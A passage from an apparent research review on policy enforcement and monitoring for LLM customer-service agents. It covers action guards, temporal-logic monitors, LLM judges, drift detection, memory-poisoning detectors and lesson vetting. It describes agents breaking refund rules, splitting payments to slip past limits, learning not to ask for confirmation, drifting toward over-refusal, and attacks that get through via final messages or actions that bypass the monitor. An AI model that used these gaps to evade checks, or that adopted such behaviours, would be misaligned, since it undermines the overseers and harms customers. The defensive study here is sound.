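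*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) allows a wider range of conditions. Each rule has a trigger (such as a planned bank transfer), one or more conditions, and a response. The response can stop the agent, ask the user, run a different action or have the model reconsider. In one example, the system asks the user before sending money to anyone outside the family. Each condition is a small function that can read the user's request and the trajectory so far. A developer could therefore express all three refund rules this way, provided the function has access to the insurance record.

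In a simulated household, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without AgentSpec and none with it. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks, so the results are weak evidence of how well AgentSpec handles hazards that nobody anticipated. In another test, the rules flagged 333 programs that a coding agent was about to run, and the researchers inspected them and judged 58 harmless. Evaluating the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole task. If a rule requires a person's decision, the agent also has to wait for an answer.

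### Rules about what influenced an action

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, called PCAS in an earlier version of the paper. FORGE is a reference monitor, a component that every protected action must pass through. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language designed for querying databases. One of its airline rules blocks a cancellation when the agent has looked up the booking, the customer's stated reason is their own error, and no other rule allows it.

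FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with links that show which events may have influenced later ones. A rule can follow these links back through any number of steps, so it can require that a supervisor approved a specific refund in the current session, or block an email that draws on both an untrusted document and a confidential file. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, FORGE blocks the action.

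The design guarantees that an action never runs if the rules deny it, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor receives accurate facts. The guarantee covers the rules as written in Datalog, even if they don't match the airline's written policy.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, running each task four times per model. The agents had the written policy in their prompts both with and without the monitor. The table shows, in percent, the average pass rate for single attempts and the share of tasks passed in all four attempts, first without FORGE and then with it.

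| Model | Airline, single attempt | Airline, all four | Retail, single attempt | Retail, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5 → 86.0 | 64.0 → 72.0 | 88.4 → 89.0 | 77.2 → 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 → 77.5 | 34.0 → 62.0 | 82.9 → 86.0 | 64.0 → 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5 → 81.0 | 76.0 → 68.0 | 87.5 → 87.3 | 74.6 → 77.2 |
| Average | 74.7 → 81.5 | 58.0 → 67.3 | 86.3 → 87.4 | 71.9 → 74.6 |

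GPT-5.2 improved the most, while Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks. The improvement came from the 33 of 150 combinations of airline task and model in which the monitor blocked at least one action. In those, the all-four pass rate rose by 45.5 percentage points. An agent can therefore often finish the task correctly after being refused an action.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) gives a larger figure for the same system, reporting that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%, with no violations while the monitor was active. With no violations, the share of violation-free runs would be 100%, so the 93% probably also reflects whether the agent finished the task. The newer results are easier to interpret because they report violations and task success separately.

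In another experiment, agents used drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration to assess possible links between drugs and health outcomes. They needed a supervisor's approval before reading the labels. Without FORGE, the agents read labels without approval in all 15 runs, 40 times in total. With FORGE, they committed no violations in 15 runs. The agents answered correctly in every run, with or without FORGE, so a judge that looked only at the answers could not have detected the violations.

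Strict rules can also block much legitimate work. On AgentDojo, a FORGE policy that checks the origin of each action reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy, which prohibits any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content, cut task completion to 33.2%. Customer service agents read untrusted content in every conversation, so the stricter policy would make them nearly useless.

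The check itself adds almost no delay. The median decision took 0.72 milliseconds with 32 agents running at once, and tasks on τ²-bench took at most 7% longer. The drug assessments took 67 seconds on average, up from 59, because the agents had to request approval and try again after each refusal.

### Guards with machine-checked proofs

A developer can also have a computer check a mathematical proof about the guard. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean, a programming language in which people can write such proofs. For τ²-bench, a model drafted rules from the written policies and people corrected them. The final 45 rules for 43 tools took 583 lines of Lean and stayed fixed throughout the experiment.

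A proof can show that a guard never permits a call that its formal rules forbid, but not that those rules match the airline's policy, because a prose policy isn't a mathematical object. Two of the 45 rules are stricter than the written policy, and the paper separately counts the calls they stop. It also measures compliance by the guard's own decisions, so a mistake in the rules would affect both the guard and its score.

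Some of LEANGUARD's other rules help against the kind of lesson that Liang and colleagues studied. For a set of business applications, it requires a new, single-use confirmation for each sensitive change. If a supervisor once told the agent not to ask, the agent may keep a note about it, but the note can't serve as confirmation for a later payment.

### Checks that rely on a model's judgement

Rules in code can't easily decide whether a customer's account of an illness sounds plausible, so some systems have a second language model judge the action. Palumbo and colleagues describe GuardAgent as a separate model that evaluates the agent's actions. According to PolicyGuard, GuardAgent chooses from a fixed set of functions and runs verification code it has generated, but it can't read the conversation or intercept an action before it runs. If that description is right, GuardAgent needs extra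 software to perform the kind of check this section describes.

ShieldAgent extracts logical rules from policy documents and checks them against the agent's history, using ordinary code for some conditions and a language model for others. The rules combine the answers in a fixed way, but the model's answers can still be wrong.

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, trained a guard model to recognise tool calls that break a particular policy. Another model wrote requests designed to get past the guard, the researchers ran the resulting tool calls in simulated environments to see which broke the policy, and the guard learned from these examples. On 254 new scenarios, the guard reduced the attack success rate by 40–44% compared with putting the policy in the agent's prompt, and it rejected fewer legitimate requests. This still leaves more than half of the successful attacks,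 so a trained guard is better suited to conditions that need interpretation than to a refund limit, which one line of code can enforce exactly.

### A minimum level of escalation

Sometimes an airline doesn't want to forbid an action but wants a person to approve it. An agent can't be relied on to ask, especially if its lessons tell it that people dislike being asked. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, let the policy set a minimum level of escalation. The design, which they call Governed APA, ranks the possible levels from least to most human involvement. The model proposes one, and the system carries out whichever is higher:

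executed level = max(proposed level, minimum set by policy)

Suppose the airline's levels are "proceed", "notify a supervisor" and "wait for approval", and that any refund above $500 requires approval. If the agent proposes to proceed with a $700 refund, the system raises the level to "wait for approval". If the agent asks for approval of a suspicious $100 refund, the system does not lower the level. The minimum level for an action depends on validated fields, such as the amount, and on rules stored outside the prompt.

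Pacella and colleagues tested this on 166 profiles of new employees, 43 of which required human approval before the employee got access to company systems. Qwen2.5 identified elevated risk in its written assessments but still chose the wrong level and requested approval for none of the 43. With the minimum in place, the system requested approval for all 43 and for nobody else. The second result is less informative than the first because it mostly follows from the design, in which the policy determines both the minimum and which cases need approval.

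Llama 3.1 made the opposite mistake, requesting approval for all 43 but also for people who didn't need it. A minimum can't correct that because it only raises the level. The guarantee also depends on accurate input. If an agent can enter the refund amount as $490 and correct it later, the rule for refunds above $500 won't apply.

### Why new lessons do not change the check

None of these benchmark results come from agents that store lessons between tasks, but an action check suits such agents well. Like the policy function ψ, the guard doesn't take the agent's memory as an input, so new lessons can't change its output for a given call in a given state.

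A simple calculation shows what this does to drift. Let q(M) be the share of tasks in which an agent with memory M proposes a forbidden call, and let m be the share of those calls that the check wrongly permits. If each such task involves one forbidden call, the share of tasks with a violation is:

violations = q(M) × m

Suppose new lessons raise q from 2% to 10%, and the check misses one forbidden call in 20. Violations then rise from 0.1% to 0.5% of tasks, compared with 2% to 10% without the check. The check makes the drift much less harmful, but violations still increase fivefold. The agent also proposes far more forbidden refunds, so the airline should count blocked calls as well as completed violations.

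The calculation assumes that m stays constant, but m could change as the agent learns. Each time the check blocks a call, the agent sees the message and may reflect on it afterwards. It might learn to confirm a passenger's insurance before offering a cancellation, as the airline wants. But it could also learn that cancellations go through when the reason is illness, and start suggesting that reason to passengers. The check would then permit more invalid cancellations even though its code had not changed.

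The check stays independent only if the airline protects it. The agent must not be able to edit the guard's code, its rules or the records the guard uses. FORGE's guarantee, for example, doesn't cover policies that let the agent modify the monitor. A guard model also shouldn't receive the agent's lessons or its explanations for its actions, since the same text could mislead both models. The check shouldn't learn from the agent's own behaviour either. *Before the Tool Call* describes AgentGuardian, a system that derives access rules from records of past runs. If those records came from an agent that had already drifted from policy, the rules could allow the bad behaviour it had picked up.

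### What an action check misses

Software can't enforce every rule in a policy. Zwerdling and colleagues set aside rules that can't be tested before a call, and LEANGUARD covers only the part of each policy that a tool check can enforce. An instruction to treat bereaved passengers with sympathy, for instance, has no obvious translation into code. The airline should keep a list of these rules, because it will have to rely on the agent and human review to enforce them.

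Mistakes in translating policy into rules are harder to notice, because the check then works as programmed. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote AgentSpec rules for the simulated household, the rules caught 71% of the risky actions. One guideline warned against pouring liquids where this could be unsafe, but the model's rule banned all pouring, even to water a plant. Another rule did not flag heating a kettle filled with wine as unsafe. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that each policy requirement has at least one rule and that each rule has a basis in the policy. Even a perfect translation will enforce the wrong outcome if the written policy is mistaken, as in the compensation clause.

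A series of permitted actions can also break the intent of a rule. If refunds above $500 need approval, an agent can pay $900 as two refunds of $450. A rule that applies to each call separately will permit both. FORGE could stop the second payment with a rule about the total refunded for each booking, but somebody has to think of that rule in advance. Organisations still need a monitor to catch an agent that pays ordinary refunds to too many passengers.

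Some actions never reach the check. FORGE doesn't cover programs that open a network connection directly, and the version of Progent that works without changes to the agent can't control the agent's built-in tools. *ActPlane* (2026) instead enforces rules in the operating system, which handles file and network access for every program on the machine. *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out that the telecom tasks in τ²-bench include necessary steps that only the customer can take. No check on the agent's tools can cover those steps.

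The agent's messages to the customer may also go unchecked. In the AgentDojo tests, the attacks that still took effect under FORGE worked through the agent's final written answer, which the monitor didn't examine. An airline agent could similarly promise a refund in writing while the payment tool remains blocked, and the airline would then have to deal with a passenger who expects the money.

An action check can't detect a call that the agent should have made but didn't. An agent that has become too quick to refuse never proposes the cancellation, so the check has nothing to examine.

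## Monitoring sequences of actions and change over time

To notice a missing call or a gradual change, the airline has to look at more than one call at a time. Within a single conversation, a rule about the order of events is enough for a monitor to detect that the agent is about to pay a refund without having verified the passenger's identity. To detect that the agent pays more refunds than it did at launch, the monitor needs counts from many conversations over several weeks.

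### Rules about the order of events

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write rules about order in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation that engineers have long used to check software and hardware. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □p means that p is true at every step from now on, and ◇p means that p is true at some step from now on. p U q means that q eventually becomes true and that p stays true until then. The rule "verify identity before any refund" becomes:

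(¬refund U verified) ∨ □¬refund

In words, the agent pays no refund until it has verified the passenger, or never pays one. The second half covers passengers who leave without verifying their identity.

After each step of the conversation, a labeller marks which of the basic facts, here "refund" and "verified", have become true. The labeller can be ordinary code or a language model. The monitor then rewrites the rule as whatever must still hold for the rest of the conversation. If the agent has only looked up a booking, neither fact is true, so the rule stays the same and the verdict is "undecided". If the agent then verifies the passenger, the rule reduces to "true" and the verdict is "satisfied". If it pays a refund first, the rule reduces to "false", and nothing the agent does later can change that. The monitor also records the steps that changed the rule, so a reviewer can see where the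 violation happened.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that the verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are always correct if the labeller makes no mistakes. They also describe a version that restarts the rule after each verdict to count repeated violations. Restarting the identity rule this way would require a new verification before every refund, which the airline may or may not want.

A monitor can't detect violations of some rules while the agent is still running. If every refund must eventually lead to a confirmation email, an agent that hasn't sent one could still do so later. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, therefore check such rules only after the run ends. A deadline removes the problem. One of the test rules in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* lets an agent in a simulated kitchen take a knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps, so the monitor can report a violation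 at the fourth step.

A rule also has to connect the right events. Under the simple formula above, a passenger could verify their own identity and then get a refund on somebody else's booking. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, wrote a stricter rule for τ-bench's online shop. The agent may read an order only after successfully looking up the customer who owns it. Their system, AGENT-C, checks each proposed call together with the earlier calls. If the call would break a rule, the model has to generate a different one.

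The table shows the percentage of ordinary τ-bench tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and the percentage in which it both followed the policy and finished the task, first without AGENT-C and then with it.

| Model | Retail, followed policy | Retail, also finished | Airline, followed policy | Airline, also finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
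| GPT-5 | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 |

The 100% scores follow from the design, because the system never runs a call that breaks its formal rules. The gain in finished tasks is better evidence that the rules helped. On 17 retail tasks where the customer pursued a forbidden goal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of them without AGENT-C and in none with it. In one of these tasks, a customer insisted on a refund to PayPal, although the shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original credit card or a gift card.

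### When stepping in does more harm than good

A monitor that has found a violation can warn the agent, block the call or end the run. Elkoussy and Perez compared these responses across seven models and twelve kinds of artificial workflow that required 2 to 50 tool calls. In one setting, the harness blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it, which the agents rarely did. Compliance improved for five of the seven models, and correct answers rose by 1.9 percentage points on average. Two strong models did slightly worse.

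In a stricter setting, the harness ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Four of the seven models did worse in this setting than in any other, including no intervention, because an agent can't recover once its run has ended. An airline could instead pass the conversation to a person after the third violation.

*The Intervention Paradox* (2026) gives a formula for deciding whether to intervene at all. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that an intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. Intervening gains p × r and loses (1 − p) × d, so it pays only if p exceeds

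p* = d / (r + d)

If an intervention rescues 30% of failing runs and ruins 10% of successful ones, it is worthwhile only when more than 25% of runs would fail without it. This threshold assumes that all runs are equally important. If a wrongful refund costs the airline ten times as much as a disrupted conversation, the threshold falls to about 3%. The airline can estimate both rates in a small trial before it lets a monitor interrupt real conversations.

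### Predicting a violation before it happens

A monitor can also try to intervene before the agent breaks a rule. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith presented this approach in *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems* at a workshop of the 2025 ICML machine learning conference, and their 2026 paper describes the experiments in full.

At each step, a language model generates several possible three-step continuations of the run. The monitor applies the rules to each continuation and estimates the risk as the share that contain a violation. If the estimate passes a threshold, the monitor intervenes. The researchers tested three interventions. The first generated five candidate actions and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations. The second added a reminder to the prompt of what the rule still required the agent to do. The third replaced the agent's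 action with one from a copy of the model that had been told the rules but not the task.

Each method was run 40 times in simulations of parcel delivery, cooking and a science laboratory. The agents had the rules in their instructions at every step, with or without the monitor. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate, and the agents' task performance did not fall significantly. The size of the improvement varied by model and simulation, but the exact reduction is unclear because the workshop abstract gives no violation rates and the full paper shows them only in a chart. Success for "at least one" of three methods is also a generous standard, because an airline has to choose a method before knowing which will work.

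The predictions assume that the agent receives no new input during the three simulated steps. This is reasonable for parcel delivery, but in a customer service conversation the passenger's next message often determines what the agent does. Simulating five continuations of three steps would also add 15 model calls to every step the agent takes. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead calculates risk from a statistical model of how an agent moves between states, which adds less than 50 milliseconds for household robots and about 100 for self-driving cars. If an airline estimated such a model from its agent's past runs, it would have to update the estimates as the agent learned.

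*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) argues that language models can help with prediction, but that building monitors and enforcing rules should remain formal. This division suits an airline that wants an early warning without letting a model's guess block a payment.

### Language models as judges of whole trajectories

Somebody has to write rules in logic, so many developers instead give a language model the policy and the complete trajectory and ask whether the agent complied. Alamdari and colleagues tested this approach by having some models judge complete logs against rules in ordinary language, while others only labelled the facts at each step and left the reasoning about order to the LTL monitor. Small models used as labellers matched or outperformed much larger models used as judges. Giving the judges the correct facts for every step did not reliably help, which suggests they struggled with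 the order of events and not just with recognising them.

A test with artificial logs supports this explanation. The models had to decide whether one event, such as the appearance of a deer, came before another. Smaller models began to make mistakes when about ten steps separated the two events, and performed close to chance at longer distances. The strongest models handled this simple rule well over gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but lost accuracy when the rule had many alternative branches. Their accuracy on such complex rules also fell as they had more rules to check at once.

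These results may understate what current judges can do, because the strongest models tested date from 2025. The main comparison also somewhat favours the LTL monitor, since the researchers used the same monitor with perfect labels to decide which answers were correct. The monitor's verdicts depend on the labellers, which were right 77–79% of the time in the delivery simulation and 98–99% in the laboratory.

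Other tests of judges support the same conclusion. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* split 50 harmful tasks into steps that each seemed harmless, and the best models distinguished malicious from harmless intent with up to 86% accuracy. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that standard monitors rated harmless records as more suspicious than malicious ones when the records were longer than about 30,000 tokens (word fragments). A judge can also read the agent's written reasoning, which may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but only while that reasoning remains readable and reflects what the agent does.

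Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether an agent is following a written policy. With DynaGuard, Qwen3-32B followed the policy in 77% of the ordinary retail tasks, up from 38%, but it both followed the policy and finished the task in only 10%, down from 26%. In one case, the agent disclosed a customer's order before checking her identity, even though DynaGuard had the policy. Tasks took 494 seconds on average with DynaGuard, 480 with AGENT-C and 333 without any guard. DynaGuard also needed about 14 gigabytes of extra graphics memory.

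### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts, because violations are rare. Suppose the airline's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 50 are violations. A monitor catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other actions:

- True alerts: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- False alerts: 0.02 × 9,950 = 199
- Share of alerts that are true: 45 / (45 + 199) ≈ 18%

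Reviewers therefore receive 244 alerts a day, more than four in five of them for actions that broke no rule. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 20 hours, a full day's work for roughly three people. The monitor also misses five violations.

Catching more violations would hardly raise the share of true alerts. Catching all 50 would raise it to only 20%, but lowering the rate of false alerts from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 69%. A monitor that was wrong about 14% of both violations and permitted actions, as 86% accuracy might suggest, would produce 43 true alerts and 1,393 false ones.

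After two hundred false alerts, a tired reviewer may start to dismiss new ones without opening the booking record. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) compare the problem to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones, and 71% report burnout. They also note that to judge an agent's decision, reviewers must understand the business as well as be practised in sorting alerts. For example, an airline reviewer has to know whether a particular insurance policy covers a missed connection.

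A second check can reduce reviewers' workload. Suppose a slower, more careful judge examines only the 244 alerts, keeps 90% of the true ones and dismisses 90% of the false ones. Reviewers then see about 60 alerts, of which two thirds are true, but the number of missed violations rises from five to between nine and ten. Anthropic used a similar arrangement for the classifiers that screen its models' outputs. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%.

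The airline also needs to know how many violations its monitor misses, which it can't learn from the alerts. It could review a random sample of the actions that raised no alert, but only five in 9,756 of these are violations, so a reviewer who read 200 a day would find one about every ten days. It is quicker to replay recorded conversations with known violations inserted and count how many the monitor catches.

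### What to record, and at what cost

A monitor can only use what the airline has recorded. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes too expensive for a large service, and that the records are often spread among companies that do not share them. They recommend recording less detail, and monitoring agents more closely where mistakes would do more harm. An airline might keep full records of every payment and cancellation, but only summaries of questions about baggage allowances.

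They also cite the network security practice of recording only one data packet in a thousand. This works for measuring common events but is a poor way to catch rare ones. At 50 violations a day, a sample of one action in a thousand would contain a violation about once every 20 days. Sequence rules need complete records of each conversation they cover, because a missing identity check looks the same as a check that nobody recorded. The airline should therefore sample whole conversations rather than single actions.

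### Why the number of alerts is a poor measure of drift

It might seem that the airline could detect drift by watching the daily number of alerts. If V is the number of violations among the day's 10,000 actions, the monitor above produces

alerts = 0.90V + 0.02(10,000 − V) = 200 + 0.88V

If new lessons triple the violations from 50 to 150, the alerts rise only from 244 to 332, because most of the original alerts were false. The airline could use the formula to estimate V from the number of alerts, but only if the rate of false alerts stays at 2%. If the agent's style changed and the rate rose to 3%, the monitor would produce about 344 alerts with no extra violations. The airline therefore needs to measure drift separately from the number of alerts.

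### Repeating a fixed set of tests

A probe set is a fixed collection of test tasks that the airline reruns after the agent's memory changes. The model, tools and policy text must stay the same between runs, so that only the memory differs. During the test, the agent should use a copy of its memory that the airline deletes afterwards. If the agent kept lessons from the test tasks, it could get better at those tasks without getting better at real conversations.

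Suppose the set has 200 probes, and the agent violates policy in 2% of them at approval and in 6% a month later. That is a rise from four violations to twelve. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 0.0195

The rise of 0.04 is therefore about two standard errors, even though the violation rate has tripled. If the airline raised an alarm at every rise of two standard errors, chance alone would trigger it in roughly one run in 40, or about once a year with weekly tests. The airline would need about 430 probes for the same rise to equal three standard errors. It would need almost 2,000 probes for a rise from 2% to 3% to equal even two.

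The airline can learn more from the same 200 probes by comparing each probe's result with its earlier one. Suppose the agent still fails the original four and now also fails eight others. If random changes were equally likely to be for better or worse, all eight would be for the worse only once in 256 times, so this is fairly strong evidence of drift. If the agent instead passes the original four and fails twelve others, sixteen results have changed, and a result at least that bad would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which is weaker evidence. The airline can tell these cases apart only if it keeps the result of every probe, not just the total. It should also run each probe several times at approval to learn how much the agent's answers vary when its memory hasn't changed.

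A probe set can also miss a sudden change. Shao and colleagues' simulated refund agent changed its behaviour between two tests only ten conversations apart. If the airline tests its agent every Monday morning and a harmful lesson enters memory that afternoon, the agent can follow the lesson for almost a week. At 100 extra violations a day, it would commit more than 600 before the next test. VentureBeat's *shadow mode drift alerts and audit logs inside the modern audit loop* describes the same problem with quarterly reviews, where hundreds of bad decisions can pass before anyone notices. The airline can shorten the delay by running a few probes after every new lesson and the full set each night.

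The choice of probes matters as well as their timing. An agent that retrieves lessons by similarity will not retrieve a lesson about missed connections when it answers probes about baggage, so a good result may mean only that no probe brought the harmful lesson into context. When the agent records a new lesson, the airline should add probes that resemble the situation the lesson came from, and log which lessons the agent retrieves for each probe.

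### Comparison with a frozen copy

Real passengers make requests that no probe set anticipates. The airline can measure drift on these requests by keeping a copy of the agent with its memory frozen at approval and sending it the same conversations. The harness records the copy's proposed actions but does not run them. A storm that doubles the number of refund requests affects both agents equally, so a persistent difference between them points to what the learning agent has stored since approval.

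A difference is not necessarily a violation. The learning agent may have found a better way to handle a request, so the airline still has to compare both proposals with the policy. The difference between the agents is clearest where they first disagree. After that, the passenger is answering the learning agent, and the frozen copy is reading a conversation it would not have had. Running a second agent roughly doubles the model calls, but the airline could run it on only one conversation in ten.

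Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a more precise version of this comparison in *DriftGuard* to find out which lesson changed the agent's behaviour. They restore the agent to the moment before an action and let it continue twice. One run uses all the retrieved memories. The other uses the same memories, except that a language model has rewritten one to remove its suspected harmful instruction while keeping the useful facts. If the original run contains a policy violation and the altered run does not, that memory probably caused the violation. They repeat each pair three times and take the majority result, because agents do not always act the same way twice.

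For an agent that has retrieved four memories, this means twelve runs with an altered memory for each action, in addition to the unaltered runs. That is practical in an investigation but far too slow during a conversation, so Pan and colleagues use the results to train a small model that estimates each memory's risk before the agent acts.

### Tracking refunds, refusals and escalations

The airline also has daily counts from its ordinary work, which cover far more cases than any probe set. If the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and pays a refund in 5% of them, the expected number is 100 refunds a day, and chance alone typically moves the count by about 10. A sudden rise to 150 would stand out within a day, but a rise to 115 would not, because single days that high are common enough.

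A running total can reveal such small, lasting changes. Each day, the airline adds the number of refunds above 105 to the total, or subtracts the shortfall, and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + refundsₜ − 105)

If the average rises to 115, the total grows by about 10 a day and passes an alarm level of 50 in five or six days. If the average stays at 100 and days vary only by chance, a false alarm occurs about once every two and a half years. In practice, days also vary because of events such as storms and school holidays, so the airline should count refunds without a recorded entitlement separately, or compare the number with the frozen copy's.

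Tracking refunds alone would miss an agent that has become too strict, so the airline also needs to chart refusals in the same way and count how many a supervisor later reverses. Escalations may fall because the agent has learned to solve more problems itself, or because it has learned not to ask, as the agents tested by Liang and colleagues did after a user waived confirmation. The number of escalations doesn't distinguish between these causes, but the airline can use it to identify which conversations to read.

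### What drift detectors have shown so far

DriftGuard is the best tested of the recent detectors. However, Pan and colleagues use "memory drift" to mean that a malicious or misleading memory diverts the agent, not that compliance changes over time. They evaluated DriftGuard on three collections of attacks that plant harmful memories. The table shows results for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, with each detector set to wrongly flag 10% of harmless memories. The last column applies the alert calculation above to their figures.

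| Benchmark | Share of memories that were harmful | Caught by Claude Opus 5 | Caught by DriftGuard | Share of DriftGuard's alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6% | 53% | 67% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 11% | 56% | 73% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4% | 40% | 55% | 19% |

The small trained model found more harmful memories than a leading general model given a few examples, but it missed between a quarter and almost half of them. It performed clearly worse without a record of what the agent had done before the memory was retrieved. A memory's text is therefore not enough to predict its effect, as Liang and colleagues also found with their agents' notes.

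DriftGuard is fast enough to run during a conversation. In a test on 100 tasks, it added 1.5 seconds and about 990 tokens per task, compared with 8.5 seconds and 3,100 tokens for a language model that inspected every retrieved memory. About 80% of DriftGuard's delay came from rewriting the memories it had flagged. But it examines one memory at a time, so it can miss harm that arises only from several lessons together. This matters because the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested became less safe as they retrieved more lessons, even though each lesson was harmless.

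Other detectors measure things less closely related to compliance. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) compares each request to a coding agent with example phrases for good and bad behaviour, and warns the agent when the request resembles the bad examples. It would not detect an agent that starts paying improper refunds in response to ordinary requests. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how far the meaning of the stored text has moved from a trusted reference record. But one short lesson about early refunds would barely change that distance, and a hundred useful notes about airport codes could change it a lot.

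None of these studies shows how soon after a bad lesson a detector would notice drift in a live agent that learns from its own work, or how often it would miss violations or raise false alerts in service at an airline. Pan and colleagues used planted memories, and the accuracy claimed in *Nautilus Compass* is for classifying requests. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that mature systems for monitoring agents at the scale of current use do not yet exist, and mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. An airline that introduces a learning agent will have to collect much of the missing evidence itself, starting with records from before the agent's memory begins to grow.

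## Reviewing lessons before they enter memory

DriftGuard looks for harmful lessons that are already in memory. An airline can also stop a bad lesson earlier, when the agent tries to store it. At that point the lesson has not yet affected any passenger, and a reviewer can compare it with the trajectory it came from.

In most reflection methods, the same model carries out the task, judges how it went and writes the lesson, with no independent review before the lesson enters memory. If the model misread a rule while acting, it will probably misread it again when it reflects. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 87 with validating it. Most of those 87 filter memories at retrieval and have no separate step that decides what to admit. Ding and colleagues suggest quarantining each new record so that the agent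 can't use it until a check confirms that its source is trustworthy and that any permission behind it is still valid.

### The self-confirmation trap

Suppose a passenger wants to change a reservation, and the policy forbids paying for changes with a travel certificate. The agent tries a certificate anyway, and the booking system rejects it. The agent reflects and concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order, so it stores advice to reorder them and try again with the forbidden payment method. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, call this a self-confirmation trap.

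A lesson is a trap only if the rules or the feedback show that the agent did something wrong during the task, and the lesson recommends or justifies what it did. An accurate note that certificates don't work for changes is not a trap, and neither is a lesson whose mistake first appeared during reflection. The "do not ask for confirmation" notes that Liang and colleagues studied aren't traps either, because those agents had done nothing wrong in the original chore.

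### Execute, Distill, Verify

Zhu and colleagues' method, EDV, divides the work among three models from different developers: MiniMax-M2.1, Mimo-V2-Flash and GLM-4.7.

In the Execute step, two of the models each attempt the task twice from the same starting point, without seeing each other's work, producing four trajectories. If one agent tries a certificate and fails while another pays with a gift card and succeeds, the comparison shows that the certificate caused the failure, not the order of the steps.

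In the Distill step, the third model reads all four trajectories, along with the policy, the tool definitions and the tool feedback. Unlike the judges in earlier methods, it puts policy compliance ahead of accuracy and efficiency when it picks the best trajectory. It then writes one to three candidate lessons, each of which must state when it applies and refer to something that happened in the trajectories.

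In the Verify step, the two models that carried out the task review each candidate separately, using the same evidence. Their instructions tell them to reject by default and to accept only lessons that are specific, useful and supported by the trajectories. A lesson e enters memory only if both reviewers, A and B, vote for it:

keep(e) = vote_A(e) × vote_B(e), where each vote is 1 or 0

None of the models is given the correct answers, and nobody reruns the task to check whether the lesson helps. When the memory is complete, the developers freeze it, and a single agent uses it for new work.

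### Fewer traps and better results

To compare methods, three people read lessons stored from a common set of online-shop tasks on which at least one attempt had failed, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. The table shows the share of lessons they judged to be traps, and the average pass rates on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. The "same tasks" are those the agent used to build its memory. For the "new tasks", Zhu and colleagues built the memory from half of the tasks, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

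| Method | Lessons that were traps | Pass rate, same tasks | Pass rate, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Direct self-reflection | 22% | 77.7% | 76.5% |
| ReasoningBank | 16% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank, four attempts per task | 11% | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| EDV | 5% | 86.6% | 85.1% |

Direct self-reflection barely improved performance on new tasks, whereas EDV kept most of its improvement. EDV raised the pass rate on the new airline tasks from 61.5% to 71.0%. These pass rates don't show how much of the gain came from fewer policy violations. Zhu and colleagues also don't report how many lessons the annotators read, so the margin of error on the trap rates is unknown.

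The final vote contributed only a small part of the improvement. EDV passed 87.1% of the retail tasks without the vote and 88.6% with it. Adding the same vote to the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank raised its pass rate from 86.0% to 86.4%. The larger gains came from the earlier steps, which compared several attempts and had a model that had not done the task write the lessons. But an average pass rate is a poor measure of how a vote affects compliance. If a bad lesson matters in one conversation in a thousand, rejecting it will hardly change the average, even if it prevents a serious violation.

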